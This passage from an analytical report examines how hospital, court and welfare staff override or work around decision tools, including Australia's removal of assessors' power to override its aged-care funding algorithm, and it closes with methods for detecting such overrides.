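Partial use is more common and can be almost as misleading. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 patients suffer a complication, and a model's warnings would prevent 100 of these if clinicians always acted on them. If clinicians act on only a tenth of the warnings, they will prevent about 10. A trial with 10,000 patients in each group would easily detect a fall from 500 to 400, but chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 30, which is enough to hide a fall of 10. The hospital might then scrap a model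 that could have prevented 90 more complications.

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* found that the model was better than cancer doctors at predicting which patients would die within three months. At thresholds where each identified 30 percent of the patients who died, the share of predicted deaths that occurred was 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points higher for the model. But the doctors did not see the model's predictions, so it had not yet helped anyone. According to the study, even a perfect model would bring no benefit if clinicians didn't trust it.

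Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three questions about risk tools in courts: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how it changes what judges decide. They conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This finding answers only the third question. For example, the Pennsylvania sentencing tool's lack of effect is poor evidence about how well it predicts, because few judges seem to have consulted it.

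Balcarcel and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how often workers follow a tool, which helps distinguish a bad tool from an unused one. If the alerts look false, successful treatment is a plausible explanation when doctors act on nearly every alert, but not when they act on very few. Unrecorded overrides, especially input adjustment, make this measure unreliable too.

A tool with disappointing results may not do better if its users follow it more often. In Dane County, showing the judge the tool's recommendations raised agreement with them by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, and that it tended to impose cash bail on too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. They also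 tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge. If the judge had followed every recommendation, the tool's influence would have been much easier to measure, but the decisions would have been less accurate.

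## How successful workarounds stop an organisation from learning

An evaluator with misleading figures could still learn about a tool's faults from the workers who correct them. Research in hospitals suggests that even competent workers who find a fault annoying rarely tell anyone about it.

At the Dutch university hospital that Blijleven and colleagues studied, clinicians repeatedly corrected predefined order sets (bundles of tests and drugs that a doctor can order together) because they knew the sets contained mistakes. Each correction gets the patient the right treatment, but if the doctor doesn't tell the people who maintain the order set, she will have to correct the same mistake next time. Managers who hear no complaints and see no harmed patients will assume that the order set works. Eventually a new doctor who doesn't know about the mistake may order the set without correcting it.

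### What nurses did about 166 problems

The best measurement of this silence is more than 20 years old. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for excellent nursing. Tucker and Edmondson counted 28 errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly, and 166 problems, meaning anything that stopped a nurse from doing a task as planned, such as a missing drug or broken equipment.

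For 93 percent of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. They also drew attention to the problem in just 7 percent of cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted even telling the department responsible. By these figures, a nurse met a problem about every hour and a half and raised one about once every two and a half shifts.

One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, which may have left that unit short. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes nurses repeatedly searching the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles. Tucker and Edmondson also saw an exception, in which a nurse reported a problem after fixing it. A new intensive-care nurse had left a specialised bed on the cancer ward. A nurse there returned it, then phoned the other unit's manager,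 saying first that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, and explained the mistake.

Tucker and Edmondson attribute the nurses' silence to three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong. Hospitals staff their wards efficiently, which leaves nobody with time to trace a fault to its source. Managers who want to empower nurses withdraw from daily work, so they aren't there when the linen runs out. Laziness does not explain the silence, since nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average.

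Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle. Seventy percent of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. When nurses needed help, they tended to ask someone they were close to rather than the person best placed to correct the problem.

Each worker can reasonably keep quiet about a fault even if the group loses time as a result. Suppose a fault takes ten minutes from each of 20 nurses once a fortnight. Reporting it properly would take one nurse two hours and have a one in ten chance of getting it repaired. A repair would save her a little over four hours in a year, so the report would save her about 26 minutes on average over that year, much less than the two hours it takes, although it would save the ward almost nine hours.

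Relying on workarounds looks stable but gets worse over time. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed, which left them less time to pursue the causes. Some burned out, and others stopped making suggestions. One nurse said, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

These problems mostly involved supplies and information, not the output of automated tools, and one small hospital provided a third of the observation hours. The 7 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often workers would report a wrong score or recommendation. They might report such an error more readily than missing linen because it could do more harm. But a caseworker who reports that the software won't accept homeless clients may have to admit that she has been inventing addresses, while a nurse who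 borrows linen has little to hide.

### When a known fault becomes normal

Organisations can also fail to learn from faults that everybody knows about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in one of the booster rockets.

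According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan was looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedure. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. They worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

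Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings were hard to read. After a flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was performing as expected. NASA repeated this pattern with foam that broke off the fuel tank, and the result was the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

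A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before *Challenger*, the space shuttle had launched 24 times without a disaster. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would have been 38 percent. Someone who has used a workaround 24 times without trouble has similarly weak evidence about how often it will fail.

People often use Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance" for staff who drift into breaking rules. At NASA, the deviation was in the hardware's performance, and Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) quotes Vaughan's conclusion that there were "no rule violations". Nobody hid the damage. Senior officials knew about it but relied on the project engineers' assessment of how serious it was, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". Unrecorded overrides are different because managers may not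 know about the fault. But *Challenger* suggests that telling them may not be enough. If staff openly make the same correction every week and the cases end well, everyone may come to regard it as part of the job.

### Why incident reports miss software faults

Hospitals ask staff to file a report when something goes wrong. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (Jabin, 2026) argues that these reporting systems suit software hazards badly because the systems were designed for discrete events with an identifiable error and visible harm. For example, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug can write down when it happened and who was affected.

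Suppose that laboratory results sometimes take hours to pass between systems, and until they arrive the doctor's screen shows yesterday's. The number looks plausible, so she carries on. She may not connect the delay with the patient getting worse two days later, and if he recovers, there is no harm to report. A colleague who has learned to phone the laboratory protects her own patients, but as a result she never has an incident to report.

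Jabin gives four other reasons why these hazards stay invisible. Automation hides how the software produces its results, and hospitals spread information across so many systems that nobody sees all of it. Workarounds make a badly designed system seem adequate. Managers judge the system by measures such as uptime and compliance with technical standards, and take a lack of incident reports as evidence of safety. Jabin expects AI to make hazards even harder to recognise, because its users often can't tell how it reached a result.

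Jabin's article argues from earlier research and doesn't count hidden hazards or the reports that staff decided not to file. Taken alone, the argument could become impossible to refute, because a hospital could treat many reports as proof of danger and few reports as proof of hidden danger. Testing it requires someone to observe the work directly, as Tucker and Edmondson did.

### Whether organisations should reduce workarounds

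Other safety researchers think this kind of improvisation keeps hospitals and power stations running. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain flaws and work only because people make them work, and that these people "continuously create safety".

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes "work-as-imagined", the idealised version of a job, from "work-as-done", what people actually do. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel regards a gap between the two as inevitable. Conditions change constantly, so nobody can write instructions that cover them all. Emergency department doctors would have almost no time to treat anyone if they had to read and apply all fifty pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache.

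Hollnagel and colleagues use the term Safety-I for the usual approach of finding out why things go wrong and removing the causes. They want organisations to add Safety-II, which studies why things usually go right. In their view, the same everyday adjustments produce good and bad outcomes, so managers who suppress the adjustments will lose the good outcomes too.

*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) cites two of the ways that Woods and Branlat say adaptation can break down. People can run out of capacity to adapt, for instance when too many patients arrive at once, or they can adapt in a way that helps their own unit but harms the wider organisation. Something like the second happened at the hospital Blijleven and colleagues described. Doctors wanted to add notes to their patient lists and found they could use a field built for the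 neonatal unit. The workaround spread quickly and annoyed the neonatal staff, who thought it was polluting their own patients' records.

Both sides agree that organisations should study how people adapt. Jabin, who draws on Safety-II, wants managers to treat workarounds as signs of weakness in the system, and Hollnagel and colleagues want managers to leave their desks and watch the work. Vaughan's research fits both sides. After *Challenger*, Vaughan studied air traffic control as a case where things mostly go right. In *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan*, an interview with Stoltz (2018), Vaughan said that one of the main questions was what controllers do that technology can't replace.

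Researchers disagree about whether organisations should try to reduce the need for adaptation. Tucker and Edmondson want hospitals to remove the causes of problems so that nurses have less to work around. Hollnagel and colleagues doubt that constraining work can make it safe, although they would still dampen harmful combinations of adjustments and use Safety-I methods for simple failures. Cook warns that new technology meant to eliminate small, frequent failures can introduce rare, catastrophic ones.

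Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) is much more critical of Safety-II. She argues that success makes people overconfident. Patients who receive the wrong medication often come to no harm, but studying those cases won't stop staff from giving it. She would instead design the whole system to stay safe when people vary how they work. Verhagen and colleagues are more sympathetic to Safety-II but acknowledge that few studies have tested whether it improves care. They suggest standardising repeatable work and leaving room for judgment where patients and conditions vary.

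That suggestion settles much of the dispute. An order set with a known mistake needs the same correction every time, and so does a form that requires a school's name for a two-year-old. Fixing either would save work without removing useful discretion. The university adviser who found classrooms close together for a student who couldn't walk far was responding to a need that no designer could have listed in advance. A manager should want less of the first kind of adaptation and protect the second. But if workers report neither, she can't tell them apart, and a rule against workarounds would stop both.

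### Who takes the blame

An organisation benefits from successful workarounds without knowing it, but when one fails, the worker responsible is easy to identify. Suppose benefits software refuses to pay anyone whose address field is blank, so a caseworker enters invented addresses for 200 homeless clients. One of them then loses his benefits because he never receives a letter about them. The false address can be traced to the caseworker, but nothing in his file shows that the software would have refused to pay any of the 200 without an address.

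*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators wrongly concluded from other readings that there was too much water. They overrode the automatic safety system by shutting off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core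 melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The override was harmful, and Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The designers had also built a control room that hid the information the operators most needed.

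Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press reported a computer error. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly immediately after a well-publicised accident. Her cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

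A caseworker who knowingly types a false address has more control than the Three Mile Island operators had, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible. The people who designed a form with no option for homeless clients are responsible too, but an investigator who starts from the file will find her first. Cook says hindsight also distorts such judgments. Every action a frontline worker takes is a gamble, and people call it reckless when it fails but hardly notice when it works. Punishing her would also give her colleagues, who still have homeless clients to pay, another reason to keep quiet.

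### When experienced staff leave

A correction that only one person knows about can disappear when that person leaves. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced hospital secretary who used a personal checklist to review patients' blood-thinning treatment around the time of surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. If a plan departed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the doctor to ask whether this was deliberate. If the secretary retired and nobody took over the checklist, more mistaken plans might reach patients, and managers would have trouble explaining the increase because the hospital's written procedures would not have changed.

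Constant fixing may wear out the people who know the most fixes. The Harvard Gazette reports that the most experienced nurses in Tucker's research were especially good at solving problems quickly. According to Tucker and Edmondson, this work exhausts nurses over time and leads some to leave. One nurse said she would quit the next day if she could find decent work with health insurance, even for less pay.

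No study seems to measure how many more errors get through after such people leave. Cook notes that organisations must continually replace departing experts, but offers no figures. Vaughan describes cuts that reduced NASA's safety staff and their skills, but those staff did formal oversight, so this is not evidence about private fixes. Experience did not seem to help the Allegheny hotline workers deal with wrong scores, but any of them could look up a family's history, whereas a new doctor cannot look up which order sets contain mistakes.

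Some fixes survive because colleagues pass them on, as the Wisconsin caseworkers did when they taught newcomers how to raise children's scores. But the reason for a fix is easier to lose than the fix itself. A new caseworker who learns to add $30 to certain payments, but not which software defect made this necessary, may keep adding it after someone repairs the defect.

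## What happened when Australia removed the power to override

Workers' corrections can also stop all at once because the law forbids them. On 1 November 2025 Australia started Support at Home, a home-care programme for older people in which an algorithm sets each person's funding level and assessors may not change the result. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the digital questionnaire that assessors fill in when they interview someone. If assessors had been catching more errors than they added, more people should have ended up with the wrong level after the change. Many more people asked for a review, but the government changed so much else on the same day that the increase is hard to interpret.

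### How answers become a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about health, mobility and home life, which can take three hours in a complex case. She enters the answers and, where they apply, results from up to 11 established clinical tests, such as those for memory, depression and continence. The algorithm then places the person in one of eight Support at Home levels, in a separate programme for more basic help, or in neither. A second algorithm sets a priority category. Another person, the assessment delegate, then approves the decision.

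The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and notices the department released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well her needs are already met, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than similar ones. Suppose Joan and Mary both need help to shower, but Joan's daughter comes every morning and Mary has nobody. They are alike in the first layer but differ in the second. If Mary also has a condition that complicates her care, the third layer might move her further up.

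The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based, which fits the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, which are statistical formulas estimated from data. Even with this third layer, the tool is much simpler than a modern machine-learning model.

Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm ignores them. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that these notes help the assessor write a support plan, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If an assessor notes that a man has begun to leave the gas on, and no scored question covers it, the note can affect the advice he gets but not his funding. Knowing facts that the tool lacked helped the Allegheny hotline workers and some of the Swedish caseworkers. However, assessors do about 24 percent of IAT assessments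 by phone, and an assessor who hasn't seen the client's home will have less to add.

### How assessors lost the override

The software has an override function that prompts the assessor for a reason, so any override made through it should leave a record. In October 2025 the department prepared notices that restricted the function from 1 November. Assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term services such as end-of-life care. They could no longer use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, and the department made no exception for First Nations people.

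Accounts differ on what assessors lost. The Medical Republic reports that the restriction took effect with Support at Home. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, writes that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool went live. Assessors had already completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 under the old home-care programme, but Support at Home began only on 1 November, so both accounts could be right. If so, no assessor ever had a general power to override a Support at Home level for a real client, and there is no earlier override rate for the new programme.

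The department does not seem to have published a rate for the old programme either. At the Senate hearing, its officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The number of people affected by the restriction depends heavily on that rate. At 200,000 assessments a year, it would be about 2,000 people annually if assessors had changed one result in 100, and 40,000 if they had changed one in five.

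Officials told senators that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Assessment organisations may have learned of the final restrictions much later, because the department wrote talking points for phone calls to them on the eve of the launch. The talking points present the change as a clarification of the assessment manual. Officials also prepared for a blunter question, which was how anyone could be sure of getting the correct result given that the department was removing assessors' ability "to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgment when filling in the tool.

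### The case for a single answer

The government's main argument is that the change makes assessments more consistent. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often got vastly different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 percent of approved packages were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Differences in people's health are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

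Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds from the old programme. The unspent funds are weaker evidence, since some people may have left money unspent because they had trouble finding anyone to provide their care. Retirement-village residents still report that problem under Support at Home, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026).

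The department adds that money for aged care is limited. An assessor who moves her client up a level may be right about his needs, but she can't weigh them against those of people still waiting whom she has never met. If persistent families are better at persuading assessors, overrides will also tend to favour them.

These are good reasons to limit discretion, but they don't require a complete ban. The department could have kept overrides and reviewed assessors who made unusually many, since the software already prompted them for reasons. The department told assessment organisations that it had no choice under the law, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a level that differs from the tool's result. This explains why the manual had to change, but not why the government made the rules so strict.

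### What the trials had tested

Work on the IAT began in 2020. In a small 2022 trial overseen by Flinders University, assessors tried it on actors playing older people and could still override its results. A three-month national trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, which gave the department data for developing the classification system.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and the released documents include part of its report. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding. Their review did not cover whether this system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, so the department couldn't cite it as support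 for removing the override, though the reviewers did not advise against removal.

The trial data also had gaps. Assessors used the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3 percent of assessments, so each scale had results for fewer than about 660 people. Most people probably didn't meet the criteria for these scales, but the small numbers left little information about those who did. Assessors also rarely used two memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

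A critique in Aged Care Insite argues that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. If an assessment used all 11 and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 57 percent of the time. The funding level should be right more often than that, because many assessments use only a few of the tests and a small error in one may not change the level. It is harder to answer the critique's other point, that no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them.

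HelloCare (2026) reports two further admissions from Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending. Nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before its launch, and the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The department replied that the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed the algorithm. This doesn't contradict the first admission, because developers can build a tool from a great deal of data without testing the finished version.

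### What came to light after the launch

The clearest sign of a fault in the tool involved motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses people, sometimes very quickly. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases. One plausible reason is that it scores what people can do now, and someone who walks unaided today may need a wheelchair in a few months. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. If assessors could have raised these clients' priority themselves, they would probably have got them help sooner, but the government might have taken longer to learn that the tool had a problem.

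Other complaints are harder to assess because they come from the trade press, and satisfied clients and assessors have little reason to contact a journalist. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the tool rated some people as needing less support than they were already receiving. Assessors complained that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job".

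The figures on review requests are better. An older person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a decision. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in 2024–25. If the 989 arrived over about seven months, people were asking for reviews roughly ten times as often as before. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Result of the request | Number |
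|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Missing from the published breakdown | 65 |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a decision, 132 (59 percent) succeeded. That rate is worrying, but people are more likely to ask for a review when they have a strong case, as with the appeals against UnitedHealth's denials. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, there would have been about 117,000 in those seven months, and fewer than 1 percent would have led to a request.

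The small share is not very reassuring either. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that relying on complaints puts too much burden on older people, especially those who lack the confidence, support or capacity for a formal process. Someone with dementia and no family nearby may accept the wrong level because nobody tells her she can question it.

A successful review also doesn't prove that the algorithm was at fault. The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, which the reviewer then corrected. The published figures don't separate these cases from ones where the answers were accurate and the level was still too low.

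### Whether assessors change the answers instead

An assessor who can't change the result might change the answers, as the Ontario caseworkers did with addresses and dates. There seems to be no published evidence that assessors have done this with the IAT. The Medical Republic's headline about a "workaround" refers to an official procedure for correcting assessments.

Under the original design, an assessment was locked once the assessor finalised it, even if she later noticed a mistake. Since 29 June 2026, a delegate has been able to send it back for amendment. The delegate then sees both the original and new results. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reports that the department calls this a "procedural refinement" and allows it only once per assessment. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called it a "potential workaround" that spares the department from admitting there is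 a problem.

A correction may be hard to tell from an adjustment. Suppose an assessor records that a woman can dress herself, and the algorithm gives her level 3. The delegate thinks this is too low and sends the assessment back. The assessor remembers that dressing takes the woman 40 minutes and exhausts her, and changes the answer to "needs some help", which raises the level to 4. The new answer may well be more accurate, but the assessor would not have reconsidered it if the first result had been higher.

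Since the system shows both results, an evaluator with access to them could check how often amendments raise the level, but could not use them to identify an assessor who chose the more generous answer the first time. In June the department also began giving assessors more information about how their answers affect the classification. This should help them complete the tool properly, but the Wisconsin caseworkers used similar knowledge to work out which scores to raise.

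Until June 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing itself instructed assessors to override the algorithm when recommending transition care, a short-term service, for people new to aged care. The department dropped that instruction in the same edition of its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) that introduced the new correction procedure.

### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

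The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results, and assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate.

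The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

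The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was right that regression equations are easy to inspect, but people outside the department need access to them, and the same email acknowledged that the Rules did not include them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was unsure whether it was detailed enough for independent experts to reproduce people's results.

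The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. Liao explains that under this process, assessors can change what goes into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

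Parliament had already debated a similar law. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to restore the override. It would also require decision notices to explain how assessors had used the tool, and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since 1 November 2025. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill passed the Senate around the start of July 2026 despite opposition from the governing Labor party. Labor later moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite, and the bill stalled.

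As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated someone's needs or priority. It would not let them lower a level that was too high, so their overrides could only add to costs. This would protect people from the errors that do them the most harm, but it would not fully address the government's concern about limited funds.

The government instead promised its own review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

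### Why more complaints need not mean more errors

Some of the rise in review requests probably reflects errors that assessors used to correct, but it may have other causes too. The override ended on the same day that a new Aged Care Act, a new programme with different funding levels, and new charges for clients took effect. The Inspector-General reports that applications for financial hardship assistance rose 88 percent in the first two months, so people were clearly having trouble with parts of the reform unrelated to overrides. Later publicity about the tool may also have encouraged people to challenge their results.

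Review requests also tend to reveal only the errors that give people too little, because people rarely object to getting too much. Suppose the algorithm sets the level too low for 300 of every 10,000 people and never sets it too high. In each of two regions, assessors with an override would correct 200 of those 300 errors, but they would also raise the level for some people who didn't need it, 50 in the first region and 400 in the second.

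| Per 10,000 people | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Level too low, with overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Level too high, with overrides | 50 | 400 |
| All wrong levels, with overrides | 150 | 500 |
| All wrong levels, without overrides | 300 | 300 |

Removing the override would double the number of wrong levels in the first region and cut it by 40 percent in the second. The number of people with a reason to complain would triple in both. The review figures therefore don't show whether the ban made decisions less accurate overall, although they suggest that more people were getting too little. If the second region is closer to reality, as the government seems to believe, the ban could have made funding more accurate while leaving more people without the care they need.

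People also disagree about what counts as an error. Under the Rules, the right level is whatever follows from the answers, so an auditor checking a decision against the Rules can find errors only in what the assessor entered. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of taking this position while forbidding assessors to correct the result. At the Senate hearing, Pocock asked what delegates were for if they had to approve a level they couldn't change. Officials replied that delegates check that the assessor has completed the tool properly. A delegate could therefore be blamed for a result she had no power to prevent, much as in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

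The Inspector-General argues that many of the programme's features also serve to ration care and limit spending. If that is true of the IAT, a level that looks too low to a nurse may be what the government intended. An override would then let frontline staff resist a budget decision, and whether they should have that power is partly a political question.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. The independent review could do both by having experienced clinicians reassess a random sample of people without knowing their assigned level. The sample would need to include people who never complained, and some whose level may be too high. If the department still has the override records from 2024–25, the review could also count how often assessors overrode the tool and read the reasons they gave.

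## Ways to make overrides visible, and what recording changes

Case records rarely show how often a tool is wrong, how many of its errors workers fix, or how many of its correct outputs they wrongly override. Some methods can recover these figures, at least roughly, but asking workers to record more can change what they do.

### Saving the tool's output

The easiest method is to save each output before anybody can edit it, along with the data that produced it. Comparing the saved outputs with the final decisions shows when a worker ignored a score or rewrote a draft, even if she didn't mention it. Australia's planned review route for exceptional cases could produce a record like this if the department keeps the algorithm's first result.

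Saved outputs are much less useful for finding input adjustment. If a caseworker enters the true date, sees a refusal and then changes the date, software that saves both versions will record the change. But an experienced caseworker knows the true date would lead to a refusal, so she enters the false one first, and the saved output matches the final decision.

A saved output also doesn't show whether the tool or the worker was right. Adding a field for the worker's reason can help, as it did at the Swedish employment service, but only if the worker realises she has overridden the tool and is willing to explain why.

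### Deciding a sample of cases again

The best way to find the tool's error rate is to have experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output or the worker's decision. The evaluator then compares their answers with both.

Suppose the office whose tool gets 8 percent of cases wrong does this for 400 cases. On average, the experts will find 32 tool errors, of which workers fixed 24, and 368 correct outputs, of which workers spoiled about 4. With so few cases, the estimates are rough. The 95 percent intervals run from about 5 to 11 percent for the tool's error rate and from about 60 to 90 percent for the share of errors that workers fixed. But 24 corrections against 4 new errors is strong evidence that overrides help in this office, so a manager wouldn't need a bigger sample to decide whether to keep them.

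The experts have to collect the facts again. If they work from a file with an invented address, they will probably agree with the payment and never learn that the software would have refused a homeless client. If they interview the client, the evaluator can enter the true facts into a copy of the software and see what it would have done. Collecting the facts again is slow. An assessment for home care in Australia can take three hours, so repeating 400 of them could take up to 1,200 hours.

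Experts also make mistakes, which can make a tool look worse than it is. If each case has a yes-or-no answer and the experts get 5 percent wrong, independently of the tool, a tool with an 8 percent error rate will appear to be wrong 12 percent of the time. Having two experts decide some of the same cases gives an idea of how large this problem is.

Another option is to run the tool silently, producing outputs for real cases that nobody doing the work sees. Workers then have no reason to adjust the data to get a particular result. If the evaluator can find out what the right answers were, she can calculate the tool's error rate before it affects anyone. But a silent run can't show which errors workers will catch after launch, or which correct outputs they will reject. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes.

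### Searching logs and data for signs of workarounds

Process mining uses the time-stamped events in software logs to reconstruct how people did their work. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues used a mix of methods to detect nurses' workarounds at a Dutch hospital. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) tracked ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a large teaching hospital, a period staff could hardly reconstruct from memory.

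Researchers can also use logs to find workarounds they didn't know to look for. At the University Medical Center Utrecht, researchers studied records of 341 emergency visits and of 31 patients on a ward for people with conditions such as stroke. They ranked the cases by how unusual they were on measures such as length of stay, the number of staff involved and the delay before someone logged an event. They showed the most unusual cases to a doctor from each department. In two interviews of about 90 minutes each, the doctors recognised 11 types of workaround.

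Some emergency patients, for example, appeared to have stayed for more than three days, although everybody leaves the emergency department within 24 hours. The software wouldn't discharge a patient until a nurse had logged certain checks, including a pain score for patients who only had trouble breathing. When the department was busy, staff sent patients home and moved their records to a list for people elsewhere in the hospital, with the label "Administrative".

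The method found unusual timing and sequences of events, but the researchers had no suitable data for the checks for suspicious values. They would therefore have missed a fictitious address entered at the normal time. They would also have missed anything the log didn't record, such as a nurse phoning the pharmacy instead of checking the system.

Evaluators can look for input adjustment by checking whether scores bunch just above a cutoff. Suppose people who score 60 or more get extra help. From the rest of the distribution, the evaluator expects about 1,000 people to score 55 to 59 and 900 to score 60 to 64, but she finds 800 and 1,100. Workers may have moved about 200 people over the line. They may also have checked borderline cases more carefully and corrected honest mistakes. She can't tell which 200 people were moved, or whether they deserved the help. To investigate individual cases,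 she would need an independent record, such as the phone log that would have distinguished the two backdated claims in Ontario.

### Watching people and letting them report

An observer who hears what the client says and sees what the worker enters can detect every form of override. Meeting recordings also preserve the discussion that a decision field leaves out, as they did in Douglas County.

Recording conversations takes a lot of work for a small number of cases, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. Recordings of child-abuse cases are also very sensitive. Eiermann and colleagues may not share the Douglas County transcripts and must destroy them when their agreement with the county ends, so other researchers won't be able to check how the team interpreted the conversations.

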